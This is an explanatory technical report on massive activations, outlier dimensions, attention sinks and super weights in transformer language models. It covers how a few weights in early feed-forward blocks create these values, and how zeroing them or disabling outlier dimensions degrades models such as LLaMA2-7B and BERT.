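# Massive activations and outlier dimensions: why transformers break when a few values are changed

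## What massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks are

Massive activations are a few values in the internal state of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the values around them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Setting four of its massive activations to zero while it processed a text ruined its predictions, but zeroing four ordinary values did no harm. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites later work in which some models were unharmed when their massive activations were suppressed.

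### The residual stream, normalization and attention

The four numbers are activations, not parameters. Parameters are the weights that training leaves behind, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Activations are intermediate results, which the model computes afresh for every text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model then keeps one vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Two types of block update it in alternation: attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. In most current language models, block *l* changes the residual stream by addition:

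$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream before the block, $F_l$ is the block's computation, and norm rescales the block's input but not the stream itself. One attention block and one feed-forward block make up a layer, so LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and 64 blocks. Some papers count depth in layers and others in blocks.

The hidden state $h_l$ is a table of numbers with one row per token and one column per dimension. Each cell is an activation. A dimension, or channel, has the same index at every token and depth. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a ten-token sentence gives a table of about 40,000 activations at each depth, and a 4,096-token sequence gives one of nearly 17 million.

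The LLaMA models and many later ones use RMSNorm (root mean square normalization) as their rescaling. For a vector *h* with *d* dimensions,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

where $g_i$ is a learned gain for dimension *i*. Leaving the gain aside, the result always has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B, whatever the length of the input. All dimensions share one divisor, so a single enormous value makes all the others at that token smaller. LayerNorm, which Phi-2 and some other models use instead, first subtracts the vector's mean, then divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned gain and bias.

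An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every token by three weight matrices to obtain a query *q*, a key *k* and a value vector *v*. The head's output at token *t* is a weighted average of the value vectors at that token and all earlier ones:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad p_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}$$

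The quantity $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in a query or key. The softmax turns the query-key products into positive weights that sum to one for each token *t*, so a head cannot attend to nothing.

After the last block, a final normalization and a matrix multiplication turn the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from these scores. The usual measure of prediction quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

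### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave what they called a loose but broad definition. An activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. The table shows their measurements of one hidden state in each of three models. These are the founding measurements of the subject, and all three models are now old.

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Top 1% | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
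|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477.3; 156.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,014.5; 467.8; 302.8 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000 times the median. The model has four massive activations if the text contains a period or a newline, and otherwise two, both at the first token. The gap between massive activations and other values is clearest in LLaMA2-13B, which has two massive activations, the smaller of them 781, while the next-largest value is 51. The definition's boundary is not sharp, and Mixtral's fifth-largest value, 302.8 against a median of about 0.3, falls almost exactly on it.

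To locate the values, Sun, Chen and colleagues ran each model on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The values always appeared in the same few dimensions, whatever the text. The tokens where they appeared varied more from model to model. LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token, and LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first period or newline. In Mixtral, LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own. A token that carries massive activations is called a spike token, a term from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026).

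Many models use a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. The researchers left it out of the 2024 measurements, so "first token" there means the first token of the text itself. When they added it, the massive activations of the two LLaMA2 models stayed at the same positions in the sequence and in the same dimensions, while some of Mixtral's moved to the BOS token.

The values are also nearly constant. Across the 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the largest in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. Ordinary activations vary much more relative to their average. At a typical top-1% position in LLaMA2-7B, the average was −0.14 and the standard deviation 0.6, so even the sign depends on the text. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B appear abruptly in the output of layer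 2, hold almost the same value until layer 30 and then fade. A few unusual weights in early feed-forward blocks produce them.

Most newer models also have massive activations, but their scale varies widely. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 newer open checkpoints in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* and found that 20 meet the 2024 criterion. The largest activation in each model ranged from the low hundreds in some of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Google's Gemma3-27B-it. Model size alone does not explain the spread, since models with similar parameter counts differ by orders of magnitude.

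Of the four checkpoints that missed the criterion, Qwen2.5-1.5B reaches an activation of 7,968, but the median at the same token is 13.9, a ratio of only about 574. The other three, all Qwen3.5 models, have small activations throughout. Chen and colleagues took the median over a single token's vector, whereas the 2024 table takes it over the whole hidden state, so the medians and ratios from the two are not directly comparable. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) extends the study to models that combine standard attention with linear attention, which takes less compute.

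### Outlier dimensions

Researchers working on model compression had earlier found a second kind of large value. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) were trying to store and multiply activations as 8-bit integers, and found that above a certain model size a few dimensions reduced the precision of all the others. They called these outlier features and defined them as having a magnitude of at least 6.0, in at least 25% of layers, at 6% or more of the tokens. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 such values per sequence, all in six dimensions.

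This report uses "outlier dimension" for a dimension whose values or parameters are unusually large across many tokens and layers. A massive activation is a single cell in the table of activations, while an outlier dimension is a whole column. The size threshold is 6 for an outlier feature and 100 for a massive activation.

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations and outlier features occur in the same dimensions. Using the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues, and requiring a dimension to meet them on more than 90 of 100 sequences, they found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None was a dimension with massive activations. The definitions make this result more likely, because two large values among 4,096 tokens fall far short of the required 6%, but they don't guarantee it. Dimension 1415 would have counted as both if, besides its enormous value at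 the first token, it had held values of 10 or 20 at enough ordinary tokens.

In the large version of MAE, a vision transformer, dimension 927 has uniformly large values at every token, but the researchers found no massive activations.

The separation is less clear for parameters. Dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B contains one of the two massive activations and also has an outlier weight in the normalization step. Earlier work had found that zeroing such weights badly damages the model. Deleting "dimension 2100" could therefore mean removing one cell, a whole column or a weight, and results for one of these interventions do not automatically apply to the others.

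### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a pattern in the attention weights, not in the residual stream. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, even when those tokens are irrelevant to the prediction. They attributed this to the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one, so a head must still place its attention somewhere when no earlier token is relevant. The first tokens can serve this purpose because they are visible from every later position.

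One of their tests checked whether the first tokens matter for their position or their meaning. They ran LLaMA2-13B on a book, keeping only the keys and values of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and measured a perplexity of 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with newlines, the perplexity was 5.60, so the original words mattered little.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, give a numerical criterion. Add up the attention that token *j* receives from all *L* tokens in the sequence, and call *j* a sink if the total is more than τ times the average total:

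$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{i,j} > \tau \cdot \mu_A$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*. The weights each token gives sum to one, so the average total $\mu_A$ is always 1. The survey mentions 1,000 as a value for τ. By that standard, a sink in a sequence of 4,096 tokens must receive about a quarter of all attention, and no token could qualify in a sequence of fewer than 1,000 tokens. Su and colleagues also require that a sink carry little information, as BOS or a delimiter does, because attention is supposed to go to tokens with relevant content.

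Sinks and spike tokens are very often the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the first token and the first period or newline from layer 3 onward, right after the massive activations appear. But the overlap is not necessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models in which they suppressed one phenomenon and kept the other.

### Jacobians, local linear models and the size of a change

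A transformer's blocks are nonlinear, but near any given hidden state a linear map can approximate them. The tool for this is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. For one step of the residual stream, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write it as

$$J_l = \frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the rate at which dimension *i* of the output changes when dimension *j* of the input changes by a very small amount. A local linear model uses this matrix in place of the real computation *f*, which may be one block or many layers:

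$$f(h + \Delta) \approx f(h) + J\Delta$$

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a layer's contribution, which is what the layer adds to the stream.

Some linear maps called Jacobians aren't guaranteed to approximate a model's behavior at nearby states. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs a "detached" Jacobian that reproduces a model's output almost exactly, but only at the input for which it was computed. The Jacobian lens in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts and uses the average in place of all later layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that such an average need not behave like any of the matrices averaged.

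Even an exact Jacobian describes only very small changes. For a smooth function, the error of the linear approximation shrinks roughly with the square of Δ and is negligible when Δ is small enough. First derivatives alone don't guarantee that the approximation is accurate for a finite perturbation, which has a fixed and possibly large size.

The standard experiments on large activations all make finite changes. Zeroing sets a value to 0 during a forward pass, while the model processes a text. Mean replacement sets it to its average over many inputs. Clamping holds a whole dimension at one fixed value at every token and layer boundary. The size of the change depends on the original value. Zeroing a median activation in LLaMA2-7B moves the hidden state by about 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation moves it by about 2,600. Replacing that largest activation with its mean typically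 shifts it by around 140, which is about 5% of its value but several hundred times the size of an ordinary activation.

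## How a few weights create massive activations and the residual stream carries them

### The rise, plateau and fall of one token's values

At the first token of a text, the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B appear in layer 2 and fade after layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced both changes to individual blocks by recording what each block added to the residual stream. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds values in the thousands to dimensions 1415 and 2533. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the stream to its usual range.

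The values barely change over the 57 blocks in between, because the stream at any depth is the sum of the first hidden state and all block outputs so far:

$$h_{l+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{l} F_j(\mathrm{norm}(h_j))$$

Whatever one block adds to the residual stream stays there until another block cancels it. The middle blocks also write to the spike dimensions, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. For an activation of 2,600, each block would add roughly 3 to 26.

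Sun, Canziani and colleagues use "step-up blocks" for the blocks that add the large values and "step-down blocks" for those that cancel them. In the table, odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks, so block 14 is the feed-forward block of layer 7.

| Model | Blocks in total | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
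| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block here is a feed-forward block. Several step-down blocks are attention blocks, and in Qwen3-14B the only one is.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured the signed values involved in the cancellation. In LLaMA3.1-8B, an early layer gives dimension 788 of the first token an average value of −300.5, and the last layer adds 299.75. In LLaMA2-13B, the early value in dimension 4743 is −1,211, and the last two layers add a total of 1,238.75 (414.75 and 824). The values cancel less closely in Qwen2.5-7B, where the early value is about −9,100 and the last two layers add almost 11,900. That model has two step-up blocks, so the early value may leave out part of the rise.

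*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* describes the same rise and fall by approximating layers as linear maps. A layer's singular direction, the input direction its map stretches most, predicts the sudden growth of a token's vector. Negative eigenvalues explain the sudden decay, because the map reverses vectors along the corresponding directions.

### A feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

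The LLaMA and Qwen models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the same input. If $\tilde h$ is the normalized vector of one token, the block computes

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\tilde h)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}\tilde h)\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Row *i* of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, written $g_i$, gives one reading of the input, and row *i* of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, written $u_i$, gives the other. The first reading passes through the function SiLU, and its product with the second is the value of hidden unit *i*. LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward block. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ then carries the hidden units back to the residual stream, with a weight $w_{k,i}$ from unit *i* to dimension *k*.

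SiLU is the function $x/(1+e^{-x})$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the gate readings before and after SiLU for tokens from 1,024 sentences, in the step-up and step-down blocks of LLaMA2-7B. For spike tokens, the vector of readings kept nearly the same direction and length. SiLU therefore acts almost as the identity on these tokens, and leaving it out gives

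$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{k,i}\,(g_i^\top \tilde h)(u_i^\top \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top S_k\, \tilde h$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the block's weights and the learned gains of the preceding normalization, which the researchers fold into the weights. So the output in dimension *k* is a quadratic form in the input.

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue gives the strength with which the form responds to its eigenvector. For an ordinary dimension of LLaMA2-7B, no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. For a spike dimension, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term is enough to approximate the output:

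$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here *s* is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue, and θ is the angle between *s* and the input. The second form holds because normalization gives every input length $\sqrt{d}$. In LLaMA2-7B, $d\cos^2\theta$ is 4,096 for an input along *s* and averages 1 over random directions. An input's direction alone can therefore change the output by a factor of thousands.

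The large eigenvalue arises because, for certain hidden units, $w_{k,i}$ is abnormally large and the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. The same inputs therefore have large dot products with both rows. The block multiplies these two values together and then multiplies the result by $w_{k,i}$.

For example, suppose normalized vectors have length 5, and consider two of their dimensions. One hidden unit has $g = u = (2, 0)$, so the trigger direction is (1, 0). Its weights to two output dimensions are 10 and −6. For a token at (4, 3), both readings are 8, the hidden unit is 64, and the block adds 640 and −384. For a token at (0.4, 4.98), both readings are 0.8, and the quadratic formula gives 6.4 and −3.84. The first token's component along the trigger direction is ten times larger and its outputs are a hundred times larger, but the ratio between the two output dimensions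 is the same for both tokens.

For a token at (−4, 3), SiLU turns the gate reading of −8 into almost zero, so the block adds only about 0.2. The block therefore responds strongly to only one side of the trigger direction. The formula doesn't capture this, because squaring removes the minus sign and gives 640 again.

In LLaMA2-7B, the spike dimensions always become large together and keep nearly fixed ratios because they share nearly the same trigger direction. The table in the previous section lists four massive activations, which occur in two dimensions at two tokens. If the ratio between the dimensions is the same at both tokens, the largest value times the smallest must equal the product of the other two. The products are 2,622 × 477.3 ≈ 1.25 million and 1,547 × 802 ≈ 1.24 million, which agree to within 1%.

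SwiGLU is an efficient amplifier, but massive activations can develop without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found them in models they trained with other feed-forward designs.

### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

The amplifier needs an input along *s*, and the first token almost always provides one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token of the vocabulary at the first position and counted how many became spike tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did (99.65%), and across seven LLaMA and Qwen models the share ranged from about 98.4% to 99.93%. Most of the tokens that didn't spike were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had stayed close to their random starting values. The tokens that spiked at the first position rarely did so at later ones.

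What distinguishes the first position is that no earlier token is visible from it. The first token's attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, and the weighted average in each head reduces to the token's own value vector. The whole attention block then becomes a fixed linear map of the normalized input:

$$F_{\mathrm{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_{a} W_O^{(a)} W_V^{(a)}\, \tilde h_1$$

The sum is over the heads *a*, where $W_V^{(a)}$ produces the value vector and $W_O^{(a)}$ writes it back to the residual stream. The formula contains no queries or keys, so the map is the same for every text. In trained models, it moves almost any token's vector toward *s*. The formula explains why the outcome doesn't depend on the text that follows, but not why training produces a map with this effect.

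Periods and newlines can reach the same state at later positions. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of learned gains in the early normalization steps, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long. In several heads, such a token therefore attends mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. It is then processed almost like a first token, and the same linear maps move it toward *s*.

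In some models, a token can come first without having massive activations. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) gives an example in which Mistral-7B has them at the first period, not the first token, when the text lacks a BOS token. When BOS is placed at the start, BOS has them and the period does not. When BOS is inserted after the period, both have them. The period may lose them when BOS comes before it because it then gives part of its attention to BOS and less to itself, but the experiment did not test this.

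### One emergence layer, one gating dimension

Two later studies describe the origin of the spikes differently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) traces it to one "massive emergence layer" per model and gives the normalization step a larger role. In Qwen3-4B, the emergence layer is layer 7. Just before that layer's feed-forward block, the first token's normalized vector is much longer than those of other tokens, because its largest entries fall in dimensions with large learned gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

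They tested the two parts by removing each in turn. Without the normalization step, massive activations still appeared and persisted but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, they appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The second result is hard to reconcile with the view that only one layer creates massive activations, since removing the only source should have prevented them altogether. Other blocks can apparently produce weaker ones.

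*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) narrows the trigger down to one dimension of the feed-forward block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894 out of 2,048. In one random sequence of five tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that dimension and less than 2 in magnitude in every other dimension. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.1 in dimension 894.

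To test whether a large value in dimension 894 was enough to trigger massive activations, the researchers fed the block random vectors from a heavy-tailed distribution. The output had massive activations of up to about 400 when they moved each vector's largest entry to dimension 894, but none when they moved it to dimension 0 or 1742. The vectors didn't come from text, so the block's weights must cause this response.

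Mao and colleagues also dispute the near-identity step. Across six models, they compared the gate readings of first tokens before and after SiLU. If SiLU left the readings unchanged, the cosine similarity and length ratio would both be 1. LLaMA2-7B came closest, with 0.97 and 0.81, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had 0.23 and 0.16. The approximation therefore fails in several models if it has to hold for all hidden units at once.

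When the gating dimension has a large positive value *x*, the feed-forward block's output grows with $x^2$. SiLU leaves a hidden unit's gate value almost unchanged if the unit's gate weight for that dimension is positive, and reduces it to almost zero if the weight is negative. Each remaining unit multiplies its gate value by its up-projection value, and both grow in proportion to *x*. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 hidden units, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients of $x^2$. Its weights to the residual stream have a few very large entries, in the same pattern as the massive activations. In the Qwen models and in Ministral-3-3B, the trigger is a large negative value, and the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

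A gating dimension and a trigger direction are the same if *s* lies almost along one coordinate axis. An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the two match only roughly. They overwrote dimension 894 of the first token at the block's input and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the original value and stayed near that level at every setting from −2.5 upward, including 0. It fell to about 0.46 when they set the dimension to −7.5 or lower. If only dimension 894 mattered, setting it to 0 should have removed the spike and weakened the sink. Either other dimensions contribute to the trigger, or a much smaller spike is enough to sustain the sink.

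The accounts agree that an early feed-forward block creates the massive activations, that its weights determine which dimensions become large, and that residual addition carries the values forward. Shi and colleagues give normalization a larger role, which also fits the quadratic account because $S_k$ already includes the learned gains. The accounts mostly agree on the layer of origin too. Both studies that tested Qwen3-8B place it in layer 7, but the results differ within the Llama 3 family. Shi and colleagues give layer 6 for Llama3.1-8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, whereas Oh and colleagues give layer 2 for Llama-3-8B. Mao and colleagues also find layer 2 in a DeepSeek model built on the Llama architecture.

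### Deleting the weights that create the spikes

If a few weights create the massive activations, deleting those weights should seriously damage the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting just one can be enough. They looked for an early feed-forward block in which a hidden unit and an output dimension both had extreme values, and they call the weight $w_{k,i}$ that connects the two a super weight. Finding it takes one forward pass on one prompt. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six.

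The super weight of LLaMA2-7B connects hidden unit 7890 to dimension 2533, one of the model's two spike dimensions. Mao and colleagues started from the gating dimension and found that unit 7890 is one of two dominant hidden units in the same layer.

Oh and colleagues intervened one step earlier. They identified the five hidden units with the largest values for a BOS token and zeroed the rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ that feed them, which holds those units at zero for every token. These rows, which they call massive weights, contain 40,960 weights in Llama-3-8B, about 0.0005% of the model. They also did the reverse, keeping these rows and zeroing all others in the two matrices.

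In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the super-weight deletion in five models, using the published coordinates. In five other models, they instead deleted two of the weights with the largest magnitudes. The table gives perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| What the researchers zeroed | Model | Before | After | Study |
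|---|---|---|---|---|
| One super weight | Llama-7B | 5.67 | 1,211 | Yu and colleagues |
| 7,000 other large weights | Llama-7B | 5.67 | 6.08 | Yu and colleagues |
| Input weights of five hidden units | Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 104.6 | Oh and colleagues |
| Input weights of all other hidden units | Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 10.15 | Oh and colleagues |
| Input weights of five hidden units | Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41 | 1,786 | Oh and colleagues |
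| Two super weights | OLMo-1B | 13.09 | 47,951 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Six super weights | Phi-3-mini | 9.48 | 3,543 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Two largest-magnitude weights | Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 | 11.96 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Two largest-magnitude weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 | 12.21 | Subramanian and colleagues |

In that layer of Llama-3-8B, five hidden units matter more than all the others together. Removing the five reduced average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 73.0% to 39.4%, while removing all the others reduced it only to 71.0%. The other units matter more in the 70-billion-parameter version, where keeping only the five reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 59.4%.

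Deleting the super weight of Llama-7B shrinks the massive activation by 75%, but the smaller activation accounts for only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues deleted the weight and then restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy on seven tasks, which had fallen from 70.1% to 35.1%, recovered to about 50%, but perplexity improved only from 1,211 to 721. The weight contributes to its output dimension at every token, so much of the remaining damage probably comes from tokens without massive activations.

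Removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a period about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold. The intact model predicted "cold" after "Summer is hot. Winter is" with 81.4% probability. After the removal, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Subramanian and colleagues' results indicate that a weight's magnitude doesn't show whether it is a super weight. Every deletion at the published coordinates was catastrophic, while every harmless deletion used weights that the researchers had chosen by size alone. Yu and colleagues had already seen that some of the harmless weights in Llama-7B were larger than the super weight. Subramanian and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the unharmed models, that the super-weight effect does not apply to all language models. But Mao and colleagues found a spike-producing block with a few dominant hidden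 units in both Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so these models may well have super weights that the magnitude ranking missed.

The evidence of real robustness is better for Google's Gemma-2 models. Oh and colleagues zeroed all of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ in the corresponding layer and saw no noticeable loss of accuracy. Gemma-2 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any one block can contribute. Phi-3-medium was also more robust than the smaller Phi-3-mini.

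Mixtral's performance declined considerably when the researchers zeroed the weights of 50 hidden units, but the model did not break down completely. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several parallel feed-forward networks, or experts. In the layer where massive activations appear, the router sends BOS almost entirely to one expert, and the researchers zeroed weights only in that expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* likewise reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in open models of this type.

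One result conflicts with these findings. Raman and colleagues zeroed the massive values in the hidden units, just before $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and found almost no damage, with the perplexity of LLaMA2-13B rising from 4.355 to 4.371. They report that this also removed the massive activations from the rest of the model. But when they zeroed the massive values just after $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, perplexity rose into the thousands or higher in every model except GPT-2.

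The results may differ from those of the massive-weight experiment because different tokens were affected. Oh and colleagues held the hidden units at zero for every token, while Raman and colleagues changed only the massive values. That would fit the partial recovery in Llama-7B, but it doesn't explain why removing the same spikes one step later ruined the model. Running both deletions on the same model, and checking after each whether any massive activation remains, would help explain the difference.

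## Deleting outlier dimensions that are large at most tokens

Three years before the first study of massive activations appeared, researchers were already breaking transformers by deleting a few dimensions. They disabled each dimension at every token and in every layer, so they deleted far more than the four values whose removal ruins LLaMA2-7B. The first experiments used BERT, which Google released in 2018, and related models.

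### Two dimensions of BERT

BERT reads a whole text at once and learns by predicting tokens hidden behind a mask. RoBERTa is a version that Facebook trained for longer. Both apply LayerNorm after each block's addition to the stream, not before the block as the LLaMA models do with RMSNorm. Dimension *i* of a layer's output is therefore

$$h_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i$$

where *x* is the last block's input plus its output, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain $\gamma_i$ and bias $\beta_i$ are the same for all tokens, so extreme values of the two can make dimension *i* large almost everywhere.

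Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, called a dimension an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, dimensions 308 and 381 met this criterion. The researchers had to relax it to two standard deviations for RoBERTa and to a third of the layers for BERT-large.

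Disabling a dimension means setting its gain and bias to zero in the last normalization of every layer, so that the normalization outputs exactly 0 for that dimension at every token. Disabling both outlier dimensions of BERT-base changes 48 of its about 110 million parameters. The table gives perplexities, calculated from the average losses on hidden WikiText tokens. The random column shows the result of disabling the same number of other dimensions, averaged over 1,000 random draws.

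| Model | Outlier dimensions | Intact | Random dimensions disabled | Outlier dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.8 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 93 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 242 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 1,012 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 2,566 |

In one example, RoBERTa had to predict the hidden word "action" in a description of a film as a blend of comedy, action and horror. It was correct when intact and when two random dimensions were disabled, but it predicted "dinner" when the two outlier dimensions were disabled.

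The size of the parameters accounts for only part of the effect. In BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest gains wherever they occurred, together with the matching biases, and the loss rose from 2.30 to 2.74. Doing the same for the 24 largest biases raised it to 3.42. Disabling dimensions 308 and 381 throughout the model changed the same number of parameters but raised the loss to 4.53. Disabling the two dimensions in only the first or only the last layer had little effect, and the loss grew with the number of layers included.

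The effect also appeared outside the BERT family. Disabling two dimensions raised ELECTRA's loss from 4.8 to 8.1 and XLNet's from 5.2 to 8.4. Disabling one dimension in GPT-2 raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the small effect of disabling one dimension to GPT-2's larger size, but they also intervened differently on this model. Because GPT-2 normalizes before its blocks, they zeroed the weights with which the feed-forward blocks write to the dimension, and the attention blocks could still write to it.

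### Fine-tuning without the dimensions

BERT's users usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a specific task. Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether deleting the dimensions before fine-tuning has a different effect from deleting them afterward. They used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the table shows the change in score for five of them.

| Task | Intact score | Both disabled after fine-tuning | Both disabled before fine-tuning |
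|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 56.8 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 84.1 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 87.2 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

Disabling a random pair of dimensions after fine-tuning changed no score by more than about one point. The two outlier dimensions matter for different tasks. Disabling only dimension 308 lowered the sentence similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammatical acceptability score by 2.2, while disabling only dimension 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

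When the dimensions were removed before fine-tuning, the model recovered nearly all of its performance, so the tasks don't require these two dimensions. The other weights had come to depend on them during pre-training, and further training could remove that dependence. But the recovery is less impressive than it looks, because even a BERT with random weights can learn GLUE tasks fairly well, and the experiment did not check whether the model also regained its ability to predict hidden words.

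Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the deletion on fine-tuned models, with five training runs per task. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs, while removing two random dimensions left it at 84.5%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 44.9%, not far above the one-in-three chance level. Some of the other drops varied a lot between runs, such as the sentence-similarity score, which fell from 89.0 to 35.7 on average with a standard deviation of 15.3.

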